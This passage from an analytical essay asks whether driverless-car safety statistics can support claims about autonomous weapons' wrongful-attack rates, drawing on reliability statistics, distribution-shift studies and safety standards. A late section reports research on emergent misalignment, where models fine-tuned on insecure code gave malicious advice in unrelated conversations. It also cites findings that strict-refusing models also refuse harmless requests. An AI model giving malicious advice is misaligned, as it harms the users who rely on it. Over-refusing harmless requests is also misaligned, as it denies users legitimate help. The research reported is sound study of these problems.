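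Testers can also choose difficult situations instead of waiting for them to arise. This can expose faults quickly, but it does not by itself give a failure rate. For that, testers need the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs when the system is in use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by that situation's share of use, then add the results. Suppose tests show that a weapon makes a wrongful attack once in 10,000 engagements in open desert and once in 100 in towns. Its overall rate would be about 1 in 5,000 if 1% of its engagements were in towns, and about 1 in 330 if 30% were.

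Counting the faults that testers find can't replace this calculation. Zhao and colleagues cite an IBM study in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of those might improve safety less than fixing one that often causes failures. They also show that neither random driving nor testing chosen scenarios always improves safety more for the same number of tests. Chosen scenarios do better when the dangerous situation is rare in use, because random driving would hardly ever reach it. If the dangerous situation is common, chosen scenarios can waste effort on harmless ones.

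A simulation also has to produce failures when the real system would fail. Zhao and colleagues use invented figures to show how to check this. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data support only about 83% confidence, so the simulator does not pass. After engineers improve it, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes. More runs of the original simulator would have reduced the random error but not the bias.

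The check works in this example because near misses are common. A small real sample would usually contain no failures of a rare kind, and a simulator that left out the cause of those failures would also produce none. Their agreement would be very weak evidence that the simulator predicts rare failures correctly. Zhao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are sound, and continued checks once the system is in use.

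One advantage of testing weapons in simulation is that the designers decide which figures are fighters and which are civilians, so they can count every wrongful engagement. But the count is only as accurate as their labels, including in cases where informed people would disagree about who was a lawful target.

### What counts as a trial when the task is killing

If a weapon makes no wrongful attack in about 3,000 engagements, its operators can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 engagements without a wrongful attack. The engagements must include each kind of situation about as often as the weapon would meet it in use. Three thousand attacks on isolated tanks would be little evidence of how the weapon would perform in a crowded street.

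Comparing the weapon with soldiers could make the task easier or much harder. If soldiers attacked wrongly once in 50 engagements, 150 engagements without a wrongful attack would show that the weapon did better. But if soldiers did so once in 1,000 and the weapon were only 20% better, RAND's formula gives about 124,000 engagements. Better records of soldiers' mistakes would help set the benchmark, but they could not make up for too few trials of the weapon. In Waymo's own data, extending the human sample beyond 100 million miles while holding the fleet's miles constant made almost no difference to the uncertainty, because nearly all of the uncertainty came from the fleet.

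Waymo gathered its safety record by putting driverless cars on public roads. A military that did the same would have to attack people with a weapon whose failure rate it did not yet know. Test ranges could supply some of the necessary engagements without harming anyone, to the extent that they resemble war.

Counting engagements also leaves out most of the occasions on which a weapon could make a mistake. A drone that searches a town for an hour may see hundreds of people it could attack by mistake, even if it attacks none of them. If it wrongly attacks one in every 10,000 civilians it sees, and sees 500 on each flight, it will make a wrongful attack about once in 20 flights. Its error rate per engagement could still be low if it also attacked many obvious military targets. For a weapon that searches for targets, the number of people it observes or the hours it spends searching may be a better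 measure of exposure.

Somebody also has to keep the record. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to a regulator, and police forces, insurers and injured people often hold their own records. In war, the force that carried out an attack may have the only detailed log, and may have kept it for another purpose. A count of munitions, for example, gives the number of shots but not who was hit.

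The most serious gap in the record is wrongful engagements that nobody discovers. A weapon that explodes on impact destroys its own sensors, and investigators may never reach the site. Suppose reviewers would detect 30% of wrongful engagements, and they find none in 3,000 engagements. The record is then equivalent to only 900 fully checked engagements, and the upper bound on the rate of wrongful engagements rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300. If nobody can estimate the share that reviewers detect, the record can't be used to set a bound.

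### When one failure makes others likely

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Engagements in the same operation share weather, terrain, enemy, intelligence and software, so if one fails, others are more likely to fail too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if the engagements in an operation all succeed or fail together.

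Correlation makes the total number of failures less predictable. If each operation has m engagements and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the engagements were independent. Dividing the number of engagements by this factor gives the number of independent engagements that would provide the same information.

Suppose a military records 3,000 engagements in 30 operations of 100 each, with a correlation of only 0.05 between engagements in the same operation. The factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the record is equivalent to about 500 independent engagements. If none of the 3,000 was wrongful, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the wrongful rate of about 1 in 170, instead of 1 in 1,000. This is a rough guide, because the chance of a clean record also depends on how the failures cluster.

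Identical software makes such clustering likely. Copies of a program that receive the same input will usually make the same mistake, whereas two soldiers may misread a scene differently. For example, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day. Even separately written programs share weaknesses. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

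Adding engagements to the same 30 operations would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.05, any number of them would give no more information than 600 independent engagements. With 100 engagements in each operation, the military would need almost 18,000, spread over about 180 operations, to match 3,000 independent ones. Those operations would have to differ in the conditions likely to cause mistakes. A software update partway through could introduce a new fault in every copy, and the earlier engagements would not have tested for it.

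## When evidence from one setting counts in another

A failure rate describes a system in the conditions where it was measured. Waymo's comes from streets in five American areas, and a weapon that passes its trials has a failure rate for the test range. Anyone applying such a record elsewhere has to ask what would be different there and how much worse the system could perform as a result.

### Three ways in which a new setting can differ

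An overall failure rate is a sum over situations. If situation s makes up a share p(s) of a system's use, and the system fails in it with probability f(s), then

failure rate = Σ p(s) × f(s)

Together, the shares p(s) make up the operational profile. The rate can change in a new setting because familiar situations occur in different proportions, some situations are new, or the system has a different task.

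A change of mix is the easiest to deal with. Let q(s) be each situation's share of use in the new setting, and suppose that no situation has become more than M times as common, so that q(s) ≤ M × p(s). Then

new rate = Σ q(s) × f(s) ≤ M × Σ p(s) × f(s) = M × old rate

The weapon in the earlier example has an overall mistake rate of about 1 in 5,000 when 1% of its engagements are in towns, and about 1 in 330 when 30% are. If an army moves it from the first setting to the second, the share of engagements in towns becomes 30 times as large, so the upper bound on the new rate is 30 times the old rate, or about 1 in 170. An assessor who knew only the old overall rate could not rule out that higher figure, because all the earlier mistakes might have happened in towns.

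The assessor can use this bound without knowing the failure rate in each situation, but must know both mixes. The situations must also be narrow enough that the chance of failure in each is the same in the old and new settings. "Town" would be too broad if the old towns were deserted and the new ones were full of people.

New situations are harder, because p(s) is zero and no value of M will do. The old record gives no information about f(s), which could be as high as 1. If new situations make up a share u of use, the most that anyone can conclude is

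new rate ≤ M × old rate + u

where M now covers only the familiar situations. If 1% of situations are new, this bound is never below 1%, even if the old rate was zero. The true rate may be far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere else, such as tests in the new situations.

A different task changes f(s) itself, because it changes what counts as a failure. A taxi and an armed vehicle could drive down the same street past the same people. The taxi fails if it hits one of them, and the armed vehicle fails if it attacks someone it should have left alone. The taxi's failure rate puts no limit on the armed vehicle's, even though both face the same mix of situations. Moving from driving to the use of force involves all three changes.

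Even the mix of driving conditions is difficult to measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a car's surroundings by weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. Just two levels for each factor give 32 combinations. The assessor has to estimate how common each combination is from limited observations, so the method gives a range instead of a single figure.

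One measure of how much two settings differ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group of conditions' share of use in one setting and its share in the other. A distance of 0.05 means that no group's share differs by more than five percentage points, but the failure rate could still be up to five percentage points higher in the new setting. That bound is too loose to be useful for a weapon that may make no more than 1 wrongful engagement in 1,000. M is more informative about rare failures because it shows when a dangerous situation is no longer rare.

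### How much accuracy trained software loses

Software that learns from examples may rely on patterns that hold only where the examples came from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes shifts in the inputs, in how common each correct answer is, and in which answer is correct for a given input. A weapon might encounter all three. The air could be smokier, or more of the people in view could be fighters. In San Francisco, a man running towards the vehicle is probably trying to catch a bus, but in combat he might be an attacker. A system could recognise that scene perfectly and still do the wrong thing, because the correct answer has changed.

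A driving model can perform worse when it is moved to another city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test in which SparseDrive, a research model, was trained only on data from Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.10% to 0.51%, roughly 10 to 50 times as high, in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. A technique that adjusts the model during use recovered 8% to 46% of the loss.

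Waymo's injury rate, by contrast, varies little between American cities, so a safety record in one city can count as evidence about another if the company prepares for each. The usual preparation, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), is to record people driving in the new city and train the model further on those recordings. This is slow and expensive, which is one reason companies expand city by city. An army usually can't collect equivalent training examples from a war before it starts.

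Researchers can use simulation to find out which changes make a driving system perform worse. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. The two routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. The success rate of a rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data fell by less than 2%, so the unfamiliar routes were not simply harder to drive.

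The four strongest models lost 7.2% of a combined driving score when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, but 53.6% when they had to behave in an unfamiliar way, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. One model had apparently learned to recognise roadworks by the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign, its score fell from 100 to 0. All four models scored zero when a wall blocked the road. In most cases, the wall had a picture of a road printed on it. The model with the best score on familiar routes ranked second on the unfamiliar ones.

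These were research models in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real roads. Commercial fleets train on far more data and may do much better. But the experiment shows that a high score can come from a shortcut that works only in the original setting.

An average score can also hide much of the loss in performance when a system moves to a new setting. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) examines software that flags AI-written text. On unfamiliar collections of text, the software's general accuracy score fell, but the share of AI text it caught while wrongly flagging only 1% of human text fell much further. An army would similarly need to measure how many targets a weapon finds while almost never attacking a civilian.

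Operators also cannot rely on the system to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and text, found that models scored significantly lower on unfamiliar images, and warns that they often give wrong answers about such images with high confidence. A rule that a weapon must hold fire when its confidence is low would not help in those cases.

Performance losses after a change of setting vary too much for a standard correction. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data. All of them did worse when the setting changed. The drop was largest for predictions of childhood lead exposure, where the change was between socioeconomic groups, and smallest for predictions of voting, where it was between places.

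### Why the cause of a difference matters

Adjusting a failure rate for a new mix of situations depends on an assumption about causes. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a result from one population holds in another. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at a given age in both cities, researchers can multiply each age group's effect by its share of New York's population and add the results. Adjusting a failure rate uses the same calculation, with types of situation in place of age groups.

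Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it tends to rise with age. They find that skill differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers could not tell which calculation is right by collecting more data of the same kind.

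The same could happen with a weapon that makes more mistakes in dense crowds. People might be blocking one another from view, in which case crowd density is the right thing to adjust for. Or the dense crowds in the tests might have contained more civilians. An army that adjusted for density would then misjudge the weapon's error rate in a place where the crowds were just as dense but had a different mix of people.

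Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of the causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the population they studied and the new one. A result transfers if researchers can calculate it for the new population from the mechanisms both populations share and from what they can observe in the new population without running another experiment. If every mechanism might differ, the old experiment tells them nothing about the new population. Researchers must already know which mechanisms are shared and be willing to defend that claim, because the method doesn't discover this for them.

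### When engineers accept a service record

Safety standards have long had rules for reusing evidence. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety-related electronics, and ISO 26262 is the equivalent for cars. Both let a manufacturer justify an existing component by its history of use instead of showing that its development followed the standard. The term for this is *proven in use*.

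The rule of three gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to show that a system meets a safety limit. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* uses the example of a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Under IEC 61508, showing this takes 30 million hours without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46 million at 99%. Under ISO 26262, 70% confidence is enough, which takes 12 million hours. For the most safety-critical functions in a car, however, the limit is one incident in a billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Showing that at 70% confidence takes 1.2 billion hours. Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 mph.

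The history also has to be relevant. For the statistics to be valid, Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, require that the old and new environments be similar, that the component be the same, and that the manufacturer record every failure and all the time in use. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that this is awkward for machine learning, because the program and the chip must both be identical. Developers who retrain a model can no longer rely on its earlier record.

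The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows why the conditions are strict. The rocket reused a navigation unit that had apparently worked without fault on Ariane 4. Engineers had left some values in the unit's software unprotected because they thought those values could never grow too large, which was true on Ariane 4. Because the unit had a good record, its new users tested it less. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one of the values overflowed and the rocket failed. The unit's record on Ariane 4 gave no information about how it would work at those higher speeds.

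The other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that it had given some 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One fault appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. As operators became quicker, this very rare situation became more common, although the machine and its purpose had not changed. A change in the people around a system can be enough to change its operational profile.

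IEC 61508, as quoted by Omron, a maker of industrial controls, requires the conditions of the earlier use to be "the same as, or sufficiently close to" those of the new one. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, thinks this is too weak, and gives the hypothetical example of a temperature sensor whose software has run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The plants that use it occasionally become extremely hot, then shut down, and the sensor restarts, which clears its error log. A new customer's plant gets that hot for a few hours every day but keeps running. The supplier has also fitted new chips, which report errors more often in the heat. The log now fills up, and the sensor fails about every two weeks, when its limit was one failure in about ten years.

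Every temperature was within the sensor's specification and had occurred before, so an assessor could reasonably have called the two uses similar. Ladkin concludes that the distribution of inputs must be identical in both uses and that the supplier must be certain of detecting every failure. Few systems could meet that standard, and the bound with M suggests it is stricter than necessary if the assessor can accept a weaker claim. In the sensor's case, though, M would have been very large, and the missing restart was itself a new situation.

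A record can also be too vague to reuse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned movement. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They find that a record that counts failures without separating these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For a weapon, the equivalent would be a log that doesn't distinguish missed targets from wrongful engagements.

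ISO 26262 also doesn't cover "nominal performance", according to BSI, the British standards body. The term means how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. This gap matters here because software that mistakes a farmer for a fighter may be working exactly as its developers built it.

### How insurers borrow from other places

Insurers can't wait for identical conditions, because they have to set a price when they enter a new city. They use *credibility weighting*, which blends a place's own record with the average for a larger group:

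estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

The weight Z is E/(E + K), where E is the place's exposure and K is the random variation within a place divided by the real variation between places. A longer record gets more weight. A record also gets more weight when places are known to differ a lot, because the average across places is then a poor guide to any one of them.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, June 2026) applied this to 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities. The data include every reported crash, regardless of fault, so the crash rates are much higher than Waymo's injury rates.

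| City | Miles (millions) | Own crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These figures imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive in a city before its own record counted as much as the average. No city's record gets half the weight, so most of each estimate comes from elsewhere. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse evidence, but all four records describe the same company's cars doing the same job, with the same definition of a crash.

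The simple formula treats the four cities as interchangeable. Jang's second model relies more on data from cities that resemble the new one, so he had to measure how similar cities are. He divided seven cities into 5,239 small areas and collected data on their roads, junctions, traffic signals, land use, population, and how people travel to work. He then trained the model to treat areas as similar if human drivers had crashed about equally often in them. On a scale where 1 means identical, Austin scored 0.91 with Phoenix, and Boston scored 0.87 with San Francisco.

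Even then, the predictions for new cities were imprecise. For Boston, where Waymo had no record in the data, the 95% interval ran from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. When Jang predicted crashes in each of the four cities from the other three, the models that allowed for differences between cities did far better than one that ignored them. But measuring similarity gave no detectable advantage over treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang calculates that detecting such an advantage reliably would take about twelve cities. Human crashes may also be a poor guide to the places that are hard for software, such as construction zones.

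This calculation can't be applied from driving to lethal force. To find K, an insurer needs failure rates from several settings in the same units, and crashes and wrongful engagements don't share a unit. A weapon with no record of its own would also have Z = 0, so the calculation would use the taxis' average crash rate as the estimate of the weapon's rate of wrongful engagements.

### Combining old and new evidence cautiously

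Under the proven-in-use rules, assessors tend to accept an old record in full or reject it, and credibility weighting needs a group of comparable records. Another approach gives partial credit to a single old record. It starts from Bayesian inference, in which an assessor expresses beliefs about the failure rate as probabilities and revises them using the evidence. The weak point is the starting belief, or prior, because when failures are rare there is little evidence to correct it, and a convenient guess can determine the result.

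With *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor doesn't have to guess a full prior. They state only the few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with them, and report the most pessimistic conclusion. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the question of whether driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road tests, that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. In the worst case, the other 10% lies just above the human death rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to detect. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million.

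Now the company moves the cars from City A to City B. The assessor needs one more belief, the *no-worse-than belief*, which is their confidence that the failure rate in the new setting is no higher than in the old one. Call it φ, and call the original 90% belief θ. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case then consists of three possibilities:

- The cars are as safe as hoped in both cities, with probability φ + θ − 1.
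- They are slightly too dangerous in both, with probability 1 − θ.
- They are almost perfect in City A but slightly too dangerous in City B, with probability 1 − φ.

Safe miles in City A make it less likely that the cars are too dangerous in both cities, but they are no evidence against the possibility that the cars are almost perfect in City A and too dangerous in City B. The assessor's confidence about City B therefore can't rise above (φ + θ − 1)/θ, however far the cars drive in City A. The table shows what this means when θ is 90% and the cars have already driven 69 million miles in City A without a death. The rows for 90% and 50% apply the same formula to beliefs that the paper doesn't use as examples.

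| No-worse-than belief | Further miles without a death needed in City B | Highest possible confidence from City A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | about 19 million | 99% |
| 90% | about 120 million | 89% |
| 80% | about 170 million | 78% |
| 50% | about 300 million | 44% |
| 10% or less | no amount is enough | 0% |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles. With 50% doubt, the assessor needs more miles in City B than the rule of three would require of cars with no history. To be 95% confident about City B without driving there, the assessor would have to start out at least 95.5% sure that it was no worse.

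If the assessor is only 80% sure that City B is no worse than City A, a very long clean record in City A can eventually increase the number of miles needed in City B. As the safe miles add up, they start to suggest that the cars are almost perfect in City A, rather than merely as safe as hoped. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, University of Warwick, August 2026) applies the same approach to a smaller change. Its example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and is already 80% sure that the rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. Difficult conditions make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, so the example uses 0.9 for the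 no-worse-than belief (the probability that the car's failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter).

With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the paper's calculated confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 0.899, where it levels off. By the paper's estimate, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The confidence figures look somewhat high, since some priors that satisfy the paper's stated beliefs give about 0.83 and 0.85 instead, but in both cases the winter evidence raises confidence a little and then stops raising it.

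The car, the streets and the meaning of "failure" all stayed the same in this example. The authors leave changes to the system itself for later work. Their choice of 0.9 is also a judgement. The fall in difficult conditions from 14% to 9% is a good reason to think that summer is no worse, but the paper gives no formula for turning those percentages into 0.9. The authors hope to derive the belief from measured differences between settings.

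### What could support a no-worse-than belief about force

To apply this method to the argument from driving, someone would have to say how confident they are that a weapon's failure rate is no higher than a driverless car's. Those rates are hard to compare because they use different units. Waymo's cars have about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, while a weapon's failures are wrongful attacks per engagement. One could measure both per encounter with a person, but would then need evidence that the weapon is no more likely to attack a civilian it detects than a driverless taxi is to hit a pedestrian it passes.

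In the Warwick example, the evidence was that the car was the same and difficult conditions had become less common. A weapon would run different software, or at least software with a different purpose. Difficult conditions, such as smoke and damaged buildings, are also likely to be more common in war, and an enemy may create new ones on purpose. These differences don't prove that a weapon would fail more often than a taxi, but they leave very little to justify a high value of φ. Given the same 90% belief about the cars, someone who put φ at 50% could be no more than 44% confident about the weapon, even if the cars drove forever without a failure.

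If the weapon made very few wrongful attacks in realistic trials, an assessor might well have good reason to be confident that its failure rate was no higher than a car's. But those trials would estimate the weapon's failure rate directly, so the driving record would add almost nothing.

The driving record is more useful for narrower claims. If an army used the same software to carry supplies along mapped roads on a base, the task and most of the situations would be familiar, and an assessor could reasonably give the record a lot of weight. The record might also support a claim about one component, such as that a camera system detects a person standing 50 metres away in daylight. The physics and image processing could be the same in a taxi and an armed vehicle, which is the sort of shared mechanism that Pearl and Bareinboim require. But this evidence would cover only detection. A taxi has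 to avoid everyone it detects, so its record contains no cases in which it had to decide whether someone was a lawful target.

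## Whether safety at one task predicts safety at a different task

A weapon would run different software from a Waymo taxi, so anyone arguing from the taxi's record has to find a more general quality that made the taxi safe and that the weapon would share. Premise 2 assumes that such a quality exists.

Whether a crash rate can reveal this quality depends on its *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what people take it to measure. The first difficulty is identifying what has the quality.

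### Whose record it is

Waymo's driverless miles could be treated as the safety record of one driving system, of the way Waymo builds and tests software, or of AI in general. As the record of the driving system, they are strong evidence about how that system will do on similar roads, but they are not evidence about how any weapon would perform.

Waymo's driving record is some evidence about the safety of other products that Waymo might develop with the same method. But it is much weaker evidence than the mileage suggests, because all the miles come from one developer and amount to a single case in which a careful method produced a safe system. Driving another hundred million miles would not add a second case. The record would also be evidence about a weapon only if the weapon's developer used Waymo's method.

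Waymo's driving record shows that AI can drive safely, but not that it usually does. Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, also used AI, but that is no reason to assume its crash rate matched Waymo's. If Waymo's record doesn't apply to another company's taxis on the same streets, it can hardly apply to a weapon.

### Why a developer's method might carry over

The argument is most likely to succeed if it rests on how Waymo develops its product. Safety engineers already treat the way a product is built as evidence about it, and their standards accept that evidence in place of a service record. Some of Waymo's practices also have little to do with driving. A company that keeps its product out of conditions it can't yet handle, records each failure and recalls faulty software could do the same with a different product.

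Some evidence suggests that developers differ in this way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, compared models from seven developers on two kinds of test, one for misaligned behaviour and one for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. After adjusting for the models' capability, the audit found differences between developers with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.57, on a scale from 0, meaning the developer makes no difference, to 1. Neither figure fell below 0.27 when the researchers left out any one developer.

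Testing discipline may explain part of these large differences. However, models from the same company also tend to share training data and methods, which may be why they resemble one another. If so, their resemblance gives no reason to expect a weapon with different software to be as safe. The audit also covered only AI agents, so it can't show whether a company that is good at making one kind of machine safe is also good at making another kind safe.

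Waymo's method also relies on information that a weapons developer may not have. The school-bus citations alerted Waymo to a fault before anyone was hurt. A wrongful attack may go undiscovered, so even a developer as disciplined as Waymo might not learn what to fix.

A supplier's history of finding and fixing its own faults should still count in its favor. An army would have reason to prefer that supplier to one without such a history, but it would then have to test the weapon.

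### Whether AI models that do well on one test do well on others

Researchers can check whether success at one task goes with success at another by studying general-purpose language models, which do thousands of jobs where a driving system does one. For tests of ability, it usually does. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found average correlations between tests of 0.56 and 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It also reports a correlation of 0.70 between models' comprehension and the logarithm of their size. Size is therefore one shared cause, because bigger models tend to be better at many things.

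Some pairs of abilities may be exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores for writing code and scores for difficult general knowledge, although it compared few models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked the same AI models. Benchmarks presented as tests of the same ability mostly ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks presented as tests of the same aspect of safety did not. "Safety" may cover several separate qualities, so the study doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made.

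*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports that explanation. It examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors were needed to describe the results. The first was how strictly a model refuses harmful requests, and the strict models also tended to refuse harmless ones. The second came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline. This factor had a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness, even though Do-Not-Answer's name suggests that it measures strictness. The third factor had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness, so some kinds of safe behaviour do occur together, but it is hard to guess in advance which ones.

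Ability is also a poor guide to safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.16 between capability and misalignment scores across 40 models. Even this weak relationship was unstable, with a correlation of −0.45 for the first 21 models and 0.07 for the 19 added later. Driving well takes a good deal of ability, such as noticing a cyclist and predicting where the cyclist will go. If language models are any guide, high ability scores are little evidence about whether a system will behave well when given a different kind of decision.

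Most of these studies compare average scores, but an AI controlling a weapon needs to be right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

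Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions. They still show that a right answer to one question is imperfect evidence that a model will get a nearly identical one right. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text. Models in the same class have made advances on famous mathematics problems, so a model that excels at very hard tasks may still fail at simple ones.

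### When training on one task changes behaviour in others

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* are the best evidence that behavior at different tasks can share a cause. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were computer code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the researchers discovered this by accident.

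Later work has found part of the cause inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from four unrelated fields. All four affected the same small part of the model's internal activity, which existed before the fine-tuning and is linked to the kind of character the model's answers portray. Without intervention, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but none were when the researchers blocked that activity throughout the fine-tuning. Adding the activity to a model that had had no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

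In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers identified the model parameters involved when the effects of harmful training in one field spread to others, and removed them before fine-tuning the model on another field. This reduced the spread from the second field too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that separately fine-tuned models had changed in some of the same places, and that the activity there was partly interchangeable between them.

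These results give premise 2 some support, because they show that behaviour in one task can depend on the same thing as behaviour in another, and that researchers can find this shared cause and change it. But the experiments also show why a record of behaviour may not reveal the cause. For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course, and these models mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. Both groups had learned to write the same flawed code, so an observer who saw only their code could not have told which group would misbehave in conversation.

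The findings are less settled than they look from the percentages. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, appearing much more on some test questions than on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. It also cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers.

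These experiments are about bad behaviour spreading within a language model, and they don't show that good behaviour spreads as easily. Software that only steers and brakes may also have nothing like a character for training to change. The experiments therefore give more reason to distrust a system with a bad record than to trust one with a good record.

### What a driving record reveals about a police recruit

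People use conduct in one part of life as evidence about another. The Philadelphia police, for example, looked at applicants' driving histories. *Police Integrity and Accountability in Philadelphia* (Greene, Piquero and colleagues, 2004) compared the driving histories of 1,935 officers with their later records. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 would mean that driving history made no difference.

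| Later event | Officers affected | Pennsylvania licence ever suspended or revoked | Traffic ticket in the five years before applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental discipline | 30.6% | not significant | not significant |
| Physical abuse complaint | 16.6% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Internal investigation | 15.4% | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| Off-duty incident | 10.0% | not significant | 1.70 |
| Verbal abuse complaint | 9.8% | 1.88 | 1.76 |
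| Other misconduct | 8.5% | 1.59 | not significant |
| Shooting incident | 5.4% | 1.79 | 1.84 |

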